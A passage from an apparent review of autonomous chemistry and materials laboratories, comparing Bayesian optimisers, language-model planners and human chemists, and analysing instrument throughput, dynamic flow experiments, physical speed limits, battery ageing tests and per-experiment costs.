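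Human choices do not always beat random search. For a set of battery electrolytes, the review lists random search as 1.3 times as fast as human choices and a Bayesian planner as 6 times as fast as random search. If both factors refer to the same target, they can be multiplied, and the planner would be about 8 times as fast as human choices.

### Which optimiser works best

Xie, Wan and Chen (2026), in *RECOB*, compared ten optimisers on 14 tasks drawn from real chemistry and materials experiments. One task used the hydrogen-catalyst results from Liverpool's mobile robot. For each task, the team trained a machine-learning model on the published results and used it in place of the laboratory. Every optimiser started from the same ten results and then chose 100 more experiments one at a time. The team repeated this 20 times per task.

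HEBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation designed for complicated search spaces, ranked first overall and won eight tasks outright. Two planners that used a version of expected improvement came next, and HEBO's lead over them was small enough to be due to chance. At the end of a run, HEBO's best result fell short of the best found by any optimiser by an average of 6% of the full range. This gap was 7% to 8% for the next two planners and 20% for random search, so using a good model-based planner matters much more than picking the best one. Averaged over the whole run, one of the expected-improvement planners had a smaller gap than HEBO, so it may be the better choice for a short campaign.

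A planner's success on one problem is a poor guide to its success on the next. In one comparison, an optimiser called Gryffin came eighth out of ten, only slightly ahead of random search. But in a comparison using physical experiments on gold nanoparticles, listed by Adesiji and colleagues, Gryffin was ten times as fast as random search.

The reliability of the ranking depends on how well the machine-learning models imitate the laboratory. The best model explained 94% of the variation in results left out of its training data, and the worst only 26%. Xie and colleagues retrained the models for six tasks and got almost the same ranking of optimisers each time. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on chance differences in training, but the retrained models could still share errors because they were trained on the same data.

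The team also ran a replay, in which each optimiser received the recorded result of the unused experiment closest to its choice. HEBO fell to sixth place after 60 experiments, and a planner that used the upper confidence bound came first. Xie and colleagues think the replay puts HEBO at a disadvantage because HEBO searches narrow regions closely, and the table soon runs out of unused experiments there. That is plausible, but HEBO may also have exploited details of the machine-learning models that are absent from real chemistry. Gryffin, random search and another method that ignores earlier results took the last three places in both tests.

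*RECOB* therefore gives better evidence for which planners are broadly strong or weak than for their exact ranking. It leaves out measurement noise, and its main comparison does not test choosing experiments in batches. The leading planners take about 3 to 17 seconds to compute each choice, which hardly matters when an experiment takes several minutes or more.

### Language models as planners

A language model may have learned a great deal about the chemistry in training, so it could start with the kind of advantage the 50 chemists had. A planner also has to learn from results, and Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether language models do this. They gave some models the true results of earlier experiments and others the same results shuffled, so that each was paired with the wrong experiment. A planner that learns from its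 results should do much worse when they are shuffled.

In the main test, the models had to find genes that strongly affect a measured trait of human cells when switched off. In each of five rounds, they chose 128 genes from a list of more than 18,000, and the researchers looked up the results in existing data. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 genes with strong effects when given true results and 57.6 when given shuffled ones. On another, it found 51.8 with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. Two smaller models showed no consistent benefit from true results either.

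The models' prior knowledge still helped. Choosing 640 genes at random would have found about 23 of the important genes in the first dataset, and Claude found about two and a half times as many even with useless feedback. Gupta and colleagues' gene results are more mixed than their conclusion that classical methods consistently outperform language models. The classical methods mostly beat the two small models, in one case by 148 genes to 39, but Claude found more important genes than the best classical method on three of the five datasets.

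These models are now old, and a newer one performed very differently on the dye robot. Qin and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 only that there were inputs called x and outputs called y, so it could not use any knowledge of colour. It could write and run code to analyse the results. It still beat Bayesian optimisation on all three targets, and on the second it needed 23 mixtures instead of 34. The model must have learned from the measurements, because it had almost no other information.

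The comparison, published in November 2026, does not establish how large the advantage is. Each planner had only one run per target. Claude began with five well-chosen mixtures (an equal blend and the four pure liquids), whereas the Bayesian planner began with 12 random ones. That difference of seven could explain much of the 11-mixture gap on each of the first two targets, but not the failure on the third. Claude also tried simple formulas, which suit dyes because a mixture's absorbance is roughly the sum of each dye's contribution, while the Bayesian planner used a general-purpose model.

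Another recent test with shuffled feedback was inconclusive. *FGSS-BO* (2026) describes a planner in which a language model keeps a list of hypotheses and updates it after each experiment. On a stem-cell task, the planner ended with slightly better results when these updates used true feedback, but it made faster early progress when they used shuffled feedback. With only six pairs of runs, both differences could be due to chance. Another part of the planner kept receiving the true results, which would have reduced the effect of shuffling.

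### Chemists against a language model in a live laboratory

In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues at the University of Liverpool compared a language model with experts in a much harder physical campaign. The goal was to find a mixture that produces hydrogen from water quickly under light, by choosing the amounts of 25 ingredients. GPT-5.1 chose the first 368 experiments. Starting from those results, four of the researchers each chose 160 more experiments, in ten batches of 16, and the language model did the same twice.

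The experts found the best catalyst. It averaged 126 micromoles of hydrogen an hour over 15 repeat measurements, compared with 117 and 103 for the best catalysts from the two language-model runs. The lead over the better run was only 8%, and only one human team took part, so the result doesn't establish how people and models compare in general.

Judging by the logs, the experts may have done better because they tried a wider range of recipes. The language model had found that a detergent called SDS made one of four light-absorbing materials work much better. The experts' first idea was to try SDS with the other three, and their best catalyst combined one of these with more platinum. The experts tested 88 different recipes, while the language model tested 75 in one run and 64 in the other, partly because its instructions encouraged repeat measurements. When Yeow and colleagues restarted the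 model 20 times from the same point, 61% of its proposals used the same four ingredients.

The experts planned their first 96 experiments all at once and then chose the remaining four batches one at a time, so they could adjust their plan only five times, compared with ten for the language model. The model's more frequent feedback did not make up for its narrower search.

The language model also made mistakes. It once proposed a batch identical to the one before. Late in one run, it returned to an amount of platinum that had been best under earlier test conditions, although it had already found a better amount for the current ones. This affected all the remaining batches.

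The experts spent 34.7 person-hours choosing experiments, or about 13 minutes per experiment. According to the summary in *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the language model needed about one hour of reasoning and ran experiments at twice the experts' rate. That hour excludes the time people spent checking the model's work and restarting it when its data analysis failed. Even so, the saving could be worth more than an 8% better catalyst if experiments cost little. At that rate, the model could have run 320 experiments while the experts ran 160, but nobody has tested whether it would have caught up with them.

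### Combining the two

Combining a language model with Bayesian optimisation could pair the model's prior knowledge with more reliable learning from results. Cissé and colleagues tested such combinations on a ten-setting version of the hydrogen problem and on a simulated game of pétanque, and found that they beat Bayesian optimisation alone. Gupta and colleagues also improved on the plain language model with a simple hybrid, in which the model names a few promising genes or molecules and a separate program fills the batch with similar ones. Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, used the language model as the surrogate model within Bayesian optimisation, where it predicts results and their uncertainty from descriptions in ordinary language.

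In Óptima, a system built by Möller and colleagues, a language model sets up the campaign and writes the program that runs it. Bayesian optimisation then chooses the experiments, and the language model steps in when something needs interpreting or the plan has to change. In a five-day campaign on a flow reactor, Óptima raised the yield of a reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments.

The language model's contribution was clearer in a second campaign, which aimed for a liquid whose droplets have a contact angle of 65 ± 1 degrees on a surface. The system detected and corrected a measurement failure partway through, and lowered the angle from 71.4 to 67.8 degrees. It then concluded that the available ingredients probably could not produce the target angle and recommended changing them. An ordinary Bayesian planner would have kept proposing mixtures of the same ingredients until the budget ran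 out.

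## How fast instruments can make and measure samples

The length of each round of a campaign and the number of samples in it depend on the equipment. A short calculation can identify which piece limits the whole laboratory. Speeding up that piece is harder, and chemistry and physics set a minimum time for some processes.

### Finding the bottleneck

Most automated laboratories pass samples along a line of stations. In a ceramics laboratory these might be a doser that weighs out powders, a furnace and an X-ray diffractometer. Every sample has to go through every station, so over a long run the line can't work faster than its slowest station:

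line throughput = lowest value of (samples held / time per load) across the stations.

Latency follows a different rule, because a sample spends time at every station and may also wait between them:

latency = sum of the stage times + any waiting.

In an illustrative line, a doser prepares one sample every five minutes, or 12 an hour. The furnace, like the oven described earlier, holds 16 samples for eight hours, which works out to 2 an hour. The diffractometer takes ten minutes per sample, or 6 an hour. The furnace limits the line to 2 samples an hour, so the diffractometer is idle two-thirds of the time.

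A single sample that never had to wait would take 8 hours 15 minutes, but the 16 samples in a load wait for each other. Dosing the load takes 80 minutes, firing takes 480 and measuring takes 160, so the last result arrives 12 hours after dosing starts.

Now suppose the laboratory buys three more furnaces. The four can fire 8 samples an hour, but the diffractometer can measure only 6, so it becomes the limit and throughput only triples. Three furnaces in total would have been enough, and the fourth is useful only as a spare. Latency has not fallen, because each load still takes 12 hours.

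Latency can even rise if the staff keep all four furnaces full, because the queue at the diffractometer then grows by two samples an hour. After a day, 48 samples are waiting, and a new one waits eight hours to be measured. The queue doesn't build up if the doser starts a load only every 2 hours 40 minutes, the time the diffractometer needs for 16 samples.

The extra furnaces also leave the planner with less information for each choice. With one furnace, the planner chooses each load before the 16 results from the previous load arrive. With four furnaces and a new load every 2 hours 40 minutes, 56 results are missing at each choice. If the planner needs recent results to choose well, the campaign will therefore speed up by less than a factor of three.

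### Ways to raise throughput

Adding parallel stations is the simplest way to increase throughput, but it requires money and floor space. It also adds a source of error. If one of four furnaces runs ten degrees hotter than its display shows, the planner may attribute the effect to the recipe. Laboratories can detect this by including identical control samples in each furnace load, but the controls leave less room for new recipes.

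Smaller samples heat up and mix faster, and they use less reagent. Alsaiari (2025), in *Intelligent Flow Chemistry*, describes microreactors that reduce reaction volumes from millilitres to microlitres. However, less material usually gives a weaker signal, so the measurement may take longer. A recipe that works in a narrow channel may also need changes before it works in a large vessel.

A quick proxy can replace a slow measurement. AutoBot, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley Lab, makes thin films of metal halide perovskites, which are promising materials for LEDs and lasers. It measures how much light each film absorbs, what light it emits and how evenly it glows, and combines these into one quality score. This is much faster than building an LED from every film. But a film with a high score could still perform badly in a device, so the best candidates also need to be tested in one.

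In-line sensing puts the detector in the tube that carries the product, so nobody has to collect and transport a sample. It works only for properties that the detector can measure in the raw, flowing liquid. In Alsaiari's system, the detector recorded the colour of nanocrystals in the flow, but examining their structure required two washes, each with ten minutes in a centrifuge. Some instruments also need the liquid to be still. In *A framework for fully autonomous design of materials via multiobjective optimization* (2023), a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer could take data only when the flow through its cell stopped, but the reactor had to keep running.

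Continuous flow avoids the need to load vessels, and it suits settings that a pump or heater can change smoothly, such as concentration and temperature. Switching solvents is harder, although a laboratory can pump two solvents together and vary their ratio. Solid products can also block the channel.

Alsaiari recommends matching measurement speed to synthesis speed, using quick measurements to guide the planner and slower ones for detail. In the example line with one furnace, the diffractometer could spend 30 minutes on each sample instead of 10 without lowering throughput, but the last result from each load would arrive more than five hours later.

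### When stations hold different numbers of samples

The bottleneck formula assumes that any sample can go into any free place, which often isn't true because all the samples in one furnace have to share a temperature. A planner that doesn't account for this will propose batches the equipment can't run.

In *Autonomous organic synthesis for redox flow batteries via flexible batch Bayesian optimization*, Tamura, Job and colleagues (2025) dealt with limited heating capacity while improving a reaction that makes a battery ingredient more soluble in water. The planner chose the temperature, reaction time, acid strength and concentration of the starting material. The robot could prepare 15 recipes per batch but had only three heating blocks, so each batch could include only three temperatures. Testing 15 temperatures would have taken five batches.

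The team tried three solutions. In the simplest, the planner chose 15 recipes freely. The software then sorted their temperatures into three groups and moved each recipe to its group's average temperature. This can spoil a recipe, because the best acid strength at one temperature may not be the best at another. The second solution kept the same three temperatures but had the planner choose the other settings again. The third chose three temperatures first and then designed all 15 recipes around them.

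Across all the batches, the team found 11 sets of conditions with yields above 90%. The simplest method narrowed its search fastest, while the temperature-first method explored more widely and learned more slowly. Each method ran for only two rounds after a shared starting batch, so the comparison does not show which would perform best in a longer campaign.

Reaction times, which could range from 30 minutes to ten hours, caused another mismatch. Tamura and colleagues updated the planner's model only after a complete round, so the planner might not use the result of a half-hour reaction until a ten-hour one had finished. A planner that grouped reactions of similar length could get some results sooner, but it would have less freedom in choosing which reactions to run.

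### Dynamic flow experiments

Flow reactors also lose time between experiments. After the pumps change speed, the reactor still contains liquid made under the old conditions. The laboratory has to flush this out until the output matches the new settings, a condition chemists call steady state, before it can measure the product. NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) puts this idle time at up to an hour per experiment.

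The length of a steady-state experiment depends on the residence time, which is how long the liquid spends in the reactor. In the NC State system, an experiment typically takes 3.5 residence times plus five minutes to collect a sample. With a residence time of ten minutes, one result takes 40 minutes.

A dynamic flow experiment uses the liquid that a steady-state experiment would throw away. The software changes the conditions continuously while the detector keeps measuring, then calculates which conditions each portion of liquid went through. NC State's team published the method in *Nature Chemical Engineering* as *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (2025). They tested it on cadmium selenide quantum dots, tiny crystals whose size determines the colour of the light they emit.

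In a ramp, the reactor first settles at a residence time of one minute. The pumps then slow down gradually, so each portion of liquid stays in the reactor a little longer than the one before. At time t, the pump setting corresponds to a residence time of τ₀ + αt, where τ₀ is the starting value and α is the slope of the ramp. For a reactor of volume V, the flow rate is therefore V/(τ₀ + αt).

The liquid that leaves at time t_m entered at some earlier time t_i. Between those times the pumps must have pushed exactly one reactor volume through:

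∫ V/(τ₀ + αt) dt = V, from t_i to t_m.

Solving this gives the time that the liquid really spent in the reactor:

t_m − t_i = (1 − e^(−α)) × (t_m + τ₀/α).

With τ₀ = 1 minute and α = 0.6, the liquid leaving ten minutes into the ramp has spent 5.3 minutes in the reactor. Correcting for the tube between the reactor and the detector lowers this to 4.65 minutes. By 20 minutes, the residence time is about 8.5 minutes. A steady-state experiment at 4.65 minutes would take 18.6 minutes if the laboratory waited for four residence times. One 20-minute ramp therefore takes about as long as one steady-state experiment but covers every residence time from 1 to 8.5 minutes.

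The calculation works only if each portion of liquid moves through the reactor without mixing much with the liquid around it. The team used a coiled tube with right-angle bends to limit mixing, and tested it by switching the concentration of a dye and checking how sharply the change appeared at the other end. The settings must also change slowly. Florit, Nandiwale and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic flow experiments for Bayesian optimization of a single process objective*, recommend a limit on the rate of change that is five times stricter for temperature than for the composition of the incoming liquid. A temperature change affects all the liquid in the reactor at once, whereas composition changes only at the inlet.

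The factor of ten comes from comparing the time the ramps took with the time separate steady-state experiments would need for the same results. The team ran 15 ramps of 24 minutes each, or 360 minutes in total, and read off results at half-minute steps in residence time. A typical ramp gave 16 results, for residence times from 1.0 to 8.5 minutes. These times add up to 76 minutes, and separate steady-state experiments would need four times that, or 304 minutes. For all 15 ramps, the steady-state total is 4,414 minutes, so the dynamic method is 12.3 times faster.

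The team calculated the steady-state total and did not run those experiments. The ratio also depends heavily on the time between results. With one-minute steps, the same ramp would be about 6 times faster than steady-state experiments, and with quarter-minute steps, about 25 times. Alsaiari, a co-lead author of the study, counts at least 720 results from 15 dynamic runs, compared with 15 from steady-state runs, a factor of 48. A Materials Research Society conference abstract (MRS, 2025) gives a factor of more than 100. All these figures describe the same technique, and taking readings more often would raise them without changing the experiment.

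Neighbouring results are not independent, because two results half a minute apart come from almost the same conditions. In the first ramp, the dots emitted at 552.0 nanometres after 4 minutes and at 557.2 after 5. The average of these is within 0.4 nanometres of the result at 4.5 minutes, so measuring that result added little information. All the results in a ramp also share the same temperatures and ingredient ratios, so the 15 ramps gave 234 results at half-minute steps but tested only 15 combinations of the five other settings.

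Neighbouring results share errors too. The team compared 21 dynamic results with steady-state experiments under the same conditions and found a typical difference of 4.1 nanometres, whereas repeated steady-state experiments varied by about 1.2 nanometres. The dynamic value was higher in 17 of the 21 comparisons, which suggests a systematic shift. The differences were also similar within a ramp. In one ramp, the results were 7.6 nanometres too high at three minutes and 7.2 too high at five, while in another they were off by less than a nanometre at both times.

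A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two results in a ramp have a correlation ρ, then n results determine the ramp's average level only as well as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results would. With 16 results and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.9. The ramp still shows the shape of the curve in detail, but its overall height remains almost as uncertain as after one or two ordinary experiments.

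A planner that treats the results as independent will be too confident in its model. The method of Florit and colleagues has this weakness because it treats all deviations from the ideal reactor as independent noise. However, it rewards distance between the points in a ramp, which stops the planner from choosing a ramp whose points all crowd together. *The Catechol Benchmark* (Boyne, Campos and colleagues, 2025) offers a better way to test such planners. It provides 1,227 results from flow experiments on one reaction, divided into ramps, so that a planner has to select a whole ramp at a time, as it would in the laboratory.

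In the quantum-dot study, the ramps supplied only the planner's starting data. The planner then ran ten ordinary steady-state experiments for each of four target colours. The ramps gave it a very good start, but later experiments still improved on the first tries. The first tries missed the target wavelengths by 1.6 to 4.3 nanometres, and later ones came within 0.8. For the 540-nanometre target, the eighth try also produced a much purer colour than the first. These published data are less impressive than NC State's report that the planner identified the best candidates on its first try after training.

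Florit and colleagues let the planner choose the ramps. On a simple reaction with two settings, it found the best conditions in the tested range after two dynamic experiments. A dynamic experiment can last much longer than an ordinary one, so an acceleration factor based on the number of experiments could overstate the time saved.

The advantage of dynamic experiments also depends on a fast detector. Infrared and NMR instruments can give a result every one or two minutes, while chromatography, which separates a mixture before measuring it, often takes 10 to 20 minutes. Florit and colleagues see no real advantage in dynamic experiments if the analysis takes much longer than the reaction.

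### Rates that laboratories have achieved

RAISE, the robot that Óptima used for its contact-angle campaign, makes about one measurement a minute, according to Möller and colleagues. At that rate, it could theoretically make 1,440 measurements in a day without stopping. During the campaign, however, the software had to run one experiment at a time because its messages carried no labels to match results with samples. RAISE's measurements also varied 20% to 62% less than those of a conventional instrument, depending on the surface.

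Liverpool's mobile robot averaged 86 experiments a day over its eight-day campaign, or one every 17 minutes. If every batch held the full 16 experiments, the robot completed 43 batches, averaging about four and a half hours each. A table in *Machine learning approaches for electrocatalyst design in water splitting* lists its rate as about 100 experiments a day, 16% above the campaign average. The robot moved between eight stations and could work for 21.6 hours on one battery charge, according to *Progress of Artificial Intelligence in Drug Synthesis*. It took two years to develop, according to *Emerging trends in the optimization of organic synthesis through high-throughput tools*.

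AutoBot's rate is harder to establish. Berkeley Lab reports that it found the best conditions in a few weeks after testing less than 1% of more than 5,000 combinations, or roughly 50. If "a few weeks" means three, AutoBot tested between two and three combinations a day, although it may have made several films of each. Berkeley Lab estimates that manual work would have taken up to a year. Without knowing how many combinations a person would have tested in that year, a reader can't tell how much of the time saved came from working faster and how much from choosing better combinations to test.

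| System | What the figure counts | Reported or calculated rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE | Contact-angle measurements | About 1 a minute | Throughput reported for the platform |
| Mobile robot | Catalyst experiments | 86 a day | Eight-day campaign |
| Óptima's flow reactor | Reactions | 4.6 a day | 23 reactions in five days |
| AutoBot | Combinations of settings | Roughly 2 to 3 a day | Estimate, assuming three weeks |

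The experiments are too different for these rates to show which laboratory is better. The rates are more useful for checking a forecast for a similar laboratory. For instance, someone who plans to run 1,000 catalyst experiments a day needs to explain how the laboratory will do more than ten times as many as the Liverpool robot.

AlphaGalileo's *Meet Rainbow* gives only a maximum rate, for a multi-robot laboratory that can perform "up to 1,000 experiments per day" on quantum dots, or one every 86 seconds. If each reaction took 30 minutes (an illustrative figure), about 21 would have to run at once, and every later station would have to accept a new sample every 86 seconds. To give a demonstrated rate, the laboratory would report the number of finished experiments and the days they took, including stoppages. Volk and Abolhasani ask laboratories to distinguish between maximum and demonstrated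 operating lifetime as well, and to report how long the system has run both with and without human help.

Counting repeats can also make a rate look higher than it is. Tamura and colleagues produced 315 specimens, three for each of 105 different sets of conditions. The repeats made the results more reliable but did not cover any more of the search space.

### Physical limits on speed

**Reactions.** In the simplest kind of reaction, the amount of starting material falls exponentially with a rate constant k. Reaching 90% completion takes 2.3/k, and reaching 99% takes twice as long. Heating speeds up most reactions, and near room temperature a typical reaction roughly doubles in speed for every 10 °C increase. But heating also speeds up side reactions, so the product may be different.

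Sometimes the reaction time determines the product. In the quantum-dot campaign, the dots that emitted closest to 540 nanometres needed about 0.6 minutes in the reactor, while those closest to 600 nanometres needed ten minutes. Larger dots emit at longer wavelengths, and at a given temperature and concentration they take longer to grow.

**Diffusion in solids.** When powders react in a furnace, atoms have to move through solid grains. The time this takes is roughly

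t ≈ L²/D,

where L is the distance and D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly the atoms spread. With an illustrative D of 10⁻¹⁵ square metres a second, crossing a grain of 10 micrometres takes about 28 hours, and crossing one of 1 micrometre takes about 17 minutes. Grinding the powder more finely can therefore save far more time than a faster robot. A hotter furnace also helps, because D rises steeply with temperature, but some ingredients evaporate or melt before they react.

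**Heating and cooling.** A furnace that warms by 5 °C a minute needs about three hours to reach 900 °C, and it may take longer to cool. Cooling a ceramic too quickly can crack it or preserve crystals that would otherwise have changed. Even a small flow reactor needs extra time to stabilise after a large temperature change, as *A framework for fully autonomous design of materials via multiobjective optimization* reports. A planner can save time by grouping experiments at similar temperatures, but this limits the order in which it can run them.

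**Vacuum pumping.** Some thin films and measurements require a vacuum. A pump that removes S litres a second from a chamber of V litres lowers the pressure from p₁ to p₂ in a time of

t = (V/S) ln(p₁/p₂).

A pump that removes 10 litres a second would take a little over two minutes to reduce the pressure in a 100-litre chamber a millionfold. Real chambers take longer because water keeps evaporating from the walls. The evaporation rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to time, so once this water is the main source of gas, each further tenfold drop in pressure takes about ten times as long as the last. Laboratories often avoid the wait by passing samples through a small antechamber, which keeps the main chamber under vacuum.

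Many instruments count particles of light or X-rays. If a detector counts N of them, the random noise in the count is about √N, so the relative error is about 1/√N. Ten thousand counts give an error of 1%. Reducing it to 0.1% takes a million counts and therefore a hundred times as long.

On the illustrative line, halving the diffractometer's noise by counting for longer would lengthen each measurement from 10 minutes to 40. The diffractometer could then handle only 1.5 samples an hour and would replace the single furnace as the bottleneck. With a brighter X-ray source or a more sensitive detector, it could collect the same number of counts sooner. Neither would remove a systematic error, such as one caused by a badly aligned sample, which stays the same however long the instrument counts.

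### Battery lifetime and other ageing tests

Ageing tests are the hardest to speed up because the result is a length of time. A battery developer may need to know how many times a cell can charge and discharge before it loses a fifth of its capacity. If charging and discharging take one hour each, 1,000 cycles take 2,000 hours, or 83 days (illustrative figures). Even if a robot assembled the cell in minutes, the total would hardly change.

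Parallel testing raises throughput. A rack that tests 100 cells at once would finish an average of 1.2 cells a day, but the planner would still receive no results for the first 83 days. Five successive rounds of testing would take 417 days.

Accelerated tests age the cells faster by using higher temperatures, larger currents or a wider voltage range. For temperature, the usual estimate comes from the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate of a reaction is proportional to

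e^(−E/RT).

Here E is the activation energy, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. With an activation energy of 50 kilojoules per mole, ageing at 60 °C is about 8.3 times as fast as at 25 °C, so a test of 1.2 years would represent ten years of normal use. If the true activation energy were 30 kilojoules per mole, ageing would be only 3.6 times as fast, and the same test would represent just over four years.

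Even with the right activation energy, a hot test can be misleading, because the processes that damage a battery respond differently to heat. Cold can make lithium metal more likely to build up on an electrode during fast charging, so a hot test may miss this failure completely. Faster cycling can understate the damage from the slow chemical reactions that age a battery on the shelf, because it leaves less time for them. Accelerated tests are therefore good at finding weak candidates and comparing cells that fail in the same way, but much less reliable for predicting how many years a new chemistry will last.

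Early prediction uses ordinary cycling but stops sooner. Researchers train a model on cells tested to failure, then use it to estimate a new cell's lifetime from small changes in its first cycles. In the illustrative case, stopping after 100 cycles would cut each round from 83 days to a little over 8, and five rounds would take about 42 days.

The model still needs complete tests for its training data. It may also fail on a cell with a new electrolyte, which can look healthy in its early cycles and then suddenly lose capacity. The planner increases this risk because it searches for the cells with the highest predicted lifetimes, so it will tend to select cells whose lifetimes the model overestimates. The laboratory therefore has to run the best candidates for their full 1,000 cycles, which adds another 83 days. The whole campaign then takes about 125 days instead of 417, so making each round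 ten times shorter makes the campaign only 3.3 times faster.

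## What each experiment costs

Faster instruments also use up chemicals faster, so a laboratory that can run thousands of experiments may not be able to pay for the chemicals they require. Cost then limits the length of a campaign, so a faster robot no longer helps.

### Average and marginal cost

The average cost of an experiment is

average cost = equipment cost / number of experiments + reagents + consumables + labour + waste disposal + computing.

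The number of experiments is the total over the equipment's working life, and the other items are costs per experiment. Consumables include pipette tips and well plates, and some published accounts also count reagents and solvents.

The marginal cost is the cost of one more experiment on equipment already in place, so it excludes the equipment's purchase price. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot costs €100,000 and all other costs come to €10 per experiment. If the robot runs 1,000 experiments before it wears out, the average cost is €110 per experiment. If it runs 20,000, the average is €15. The marginal cost is €10 in both cases. The average cost matters when a laboratory is deciding whether to buy the robot, and the marginal cost matters when it is deciding whether to continue a campaign.

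The marginal cost can also differ between experiments. The first experiment with a new catalyst may require buying a whole bottle, while the second uses a few more milligrams from it.

### When money runs out before time

With a budget B, a marginal cost c, a throughput of r experiments a day and T days available, a laboratory can run

N = the smaller of r × T and B / c.

A laboratory that runs 100 experiments a day on a budget of €50,000 (illustrative figures) can operate for 125 days if each experiment costs €4, but for only five days if each costs €100. In a 30-day campaign, the budget, rather than time, limits the number of experiments once each costs more than about €17.

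If each experiment costs €100, doubling the throughput would only exhaust the budget in two and a half days, after the same 500 experiments. A better planner would still help, because each experiment would yield more useful information.

Cost also affects the choice of batch size. In the earlier oven example, firing batches of 16 instead of single samples saved 280 hours but used 40 extra samples. At €4 each, the extra samples would cost €160, which is a good price for 280 hours. At €100 each, they would cost €4,000, and a laboratory with little money might prefer to fire single samples and wait.

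### The flow-chemistry campaign of La Agente Óptima

Möller and colleagues published an itemised bill for Óptima's five-day flow campaign. The reaction uses light and a catalyst to attach a trifluoromethyl group (one carbon and three fluorine atoms) to a small ring-shaped molecule. The robot, RoboChem-Flex, sends each 0.65-millilitre portion of reaction mixture through a lit tube and then into an NMR instrument that measures the yield.

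The comparison is with an earlier campaign on the same platform, which Pilon, Savino and colleagues (2026) reported in *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization*. Bayesian optimisation chose the experiments in that campaign too, but a person set it up, supervised it and decided when to stop.

| | Human-directed | Agent-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 50 | 23 |
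| Best yield | 70.9% | 58.8% |
| Reagents | €73.19 | €26.07 |
| Solvents | €156.37 | €71.93 |
| Electricity | €2.96 | €3.79 |
| Language-model calls | none | €100.79 |
| Total | €232.51 | €202.58 |
| Reagents and solvents per experiment | €4.59 | €4.26 |
| Total per experiment | €4.65 | €8.81 |

The agent's model calls cost $109.55 (€100.79 at the exchange rate Möller and colleagues used), more than all its chemicals, and roughly doubled the cost of each experiment. The agent's campaign still cost 13% less than the human-directed one because it ran only 46% as many experiments.

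The chemicals for each experiment cost €4.26, of which €3.00 was for the solvent that carried the reaction mixture through the tubes and cleaned them afterwards. This took 25 millilitres of acetonitrile at €120 a litre. The reagents cost about €1.13 and the solvent in the reaction about €0.13.

The 13% saving depends heavily on when each campaign ended. The human-directed campaign reached its best yield, 70.9%, in experiment 29, and the other 21 experiments only confirmed that nothing better existed. The running totals that Möller and colleagues give suggest that the first 29 experiments cost roughly €140, about €60 less than the agent spent to reach 58.8%. Nobody could have known at experiment 29 that the search was over, but the agent's campaign included no comparable check. Möller and colleagues rightly do not claim that either strategy searches better, since they have only one campaign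 of each kind.

The agent found conditions that use less reagent, partly because its first 20 experiments were designed for economy as well as yield. But its lower yield outweighed this saving. A millimole of product (about a quarter of a gram) cost €107.60 under the agent's best conditions and €90.30 under the best conditions from the human-directed campaign.

The agent's bill covers only the 23 experiments in the final record. The platform received seven more runs: three gave no usable measurement, three belonged to a version of the campaign that the team restarted, and one never returned a result. At €4.26 each, these would add about €30, almost exactly the difference between the two totals. If the human-directed campaign's bill also left out failed runs, counting them would restore some of that difference.

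The bill excludes the cost of operators' time because nobody measured that time. The agent needed 69 messages from its operators, and a technician had to confirm that the right vials were in place. At an illustrative €50 an hour, 36 extra minutes of work on the agent's campaign would cancel its saving.

The accounts don't include equipment or waste. As an illustration, suppose the platform and its NMR instrument cost €60,000 and work for 10,000 hours, or €6 an hour. The agent's campaign occupied the platform for 34 hours and the human-directed one for about 27, which adds €204 and €164. The totals become €407 and €397, so the human-directed campaign is now slightly cheaper. The two occupancy times are not strictly comparable, because only the agent's includes setup and checks. The 23 experiments also left more than half a litre of used solvent for disposal.

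The saving is therefore too small and uncertain to show that an agent makes a campaign cheaper. The cost of the model calls is better established, at about €4.40 per experiment. That doubled the cost of a cheap reaction but would add only 4% to a €100 experiment. If model calls cost a tenth as much, the agent's total cost per experiment would fall from €8.81 to €4.86.

### What makes reagents expensive

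Óptima's reaction was cheap partly because it needed little material. The 23 experiments used 1.87 milligrams of photocatalyst in total. A photocatalyst is the compound that absorbs the light and drives the reaction, and most of the ones used here contained ruthenium or iridium, two of the rarest metals in the Earth's crust.

Many reactions in drug and materials chemistry use palladium bound to a ligand, an organic molecule that controls how the metal behaves. The ligand can be the most expensive ingredient. For *Cost-informed Bayesian reaction optimization* (2024), Schoepfer, Weinreich and colleagues collected suppliers' prices for two sets of palladium reactions. One gram of each of the 12 ligands in the first set cost $2,082 in total, or about $174 per ligand. Seven compounds in one part of the second set cost $2,105.

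The most expensive ingredients do not always give the best results. In the first set, a laboratory that knew the answer in advance could have obtained the highest yield for $144. In the part with seven compounds, the best result cost at least $1,382.

Custom building blocks are expensive because no supplier stocks them, so the price includes a chemist's work to make them to order. In *Autonomous Chemical Experiments*, Seifrid, Pollice and colleagues (2022) describe a search for laser materials that avoided this expense by using 116 building blocks they could buy, chosen under strict rules on price. Four rounds of joining these blocks could still produce about a million molecules. The joining reaction uses three molecules of one partner for each molecule of the other, so at least two-thirds of the first partner goes to waste.

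Some experiments need purer, more expensive chemicals because traces of water or metal can stop a catalyst working or spoil a thin film. In Möller and colleagues' accounts, acetonitrile cost €196 a litre for the reaction and €120 a litre for cleaning the tubes, probably because the reaction needed a purer grade.

If a ligand takes, say, two weeks to arrive, the laboratory can't test it until then, however fast the robot is. To avoid this wait, the laboratory can order every ligand it might test at the start, but it then pays for some that it never needs.

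### Smaller samples

The most direct way to spend less on reagents is to use less material per run. RoboChem-Flex typically uses 5 to 50 micromoles, or one to ten milligrams for a molecule of typical size.

Halving the reaction volume in Óptima's campaign would save only about €0.63 per experiment, or 15%, because the tubes would still need the same cleaning. Halving the carrier and cleaning solvent would save €1.50, or 35%, but too little cleaning would leave traces of one experiment in the next.

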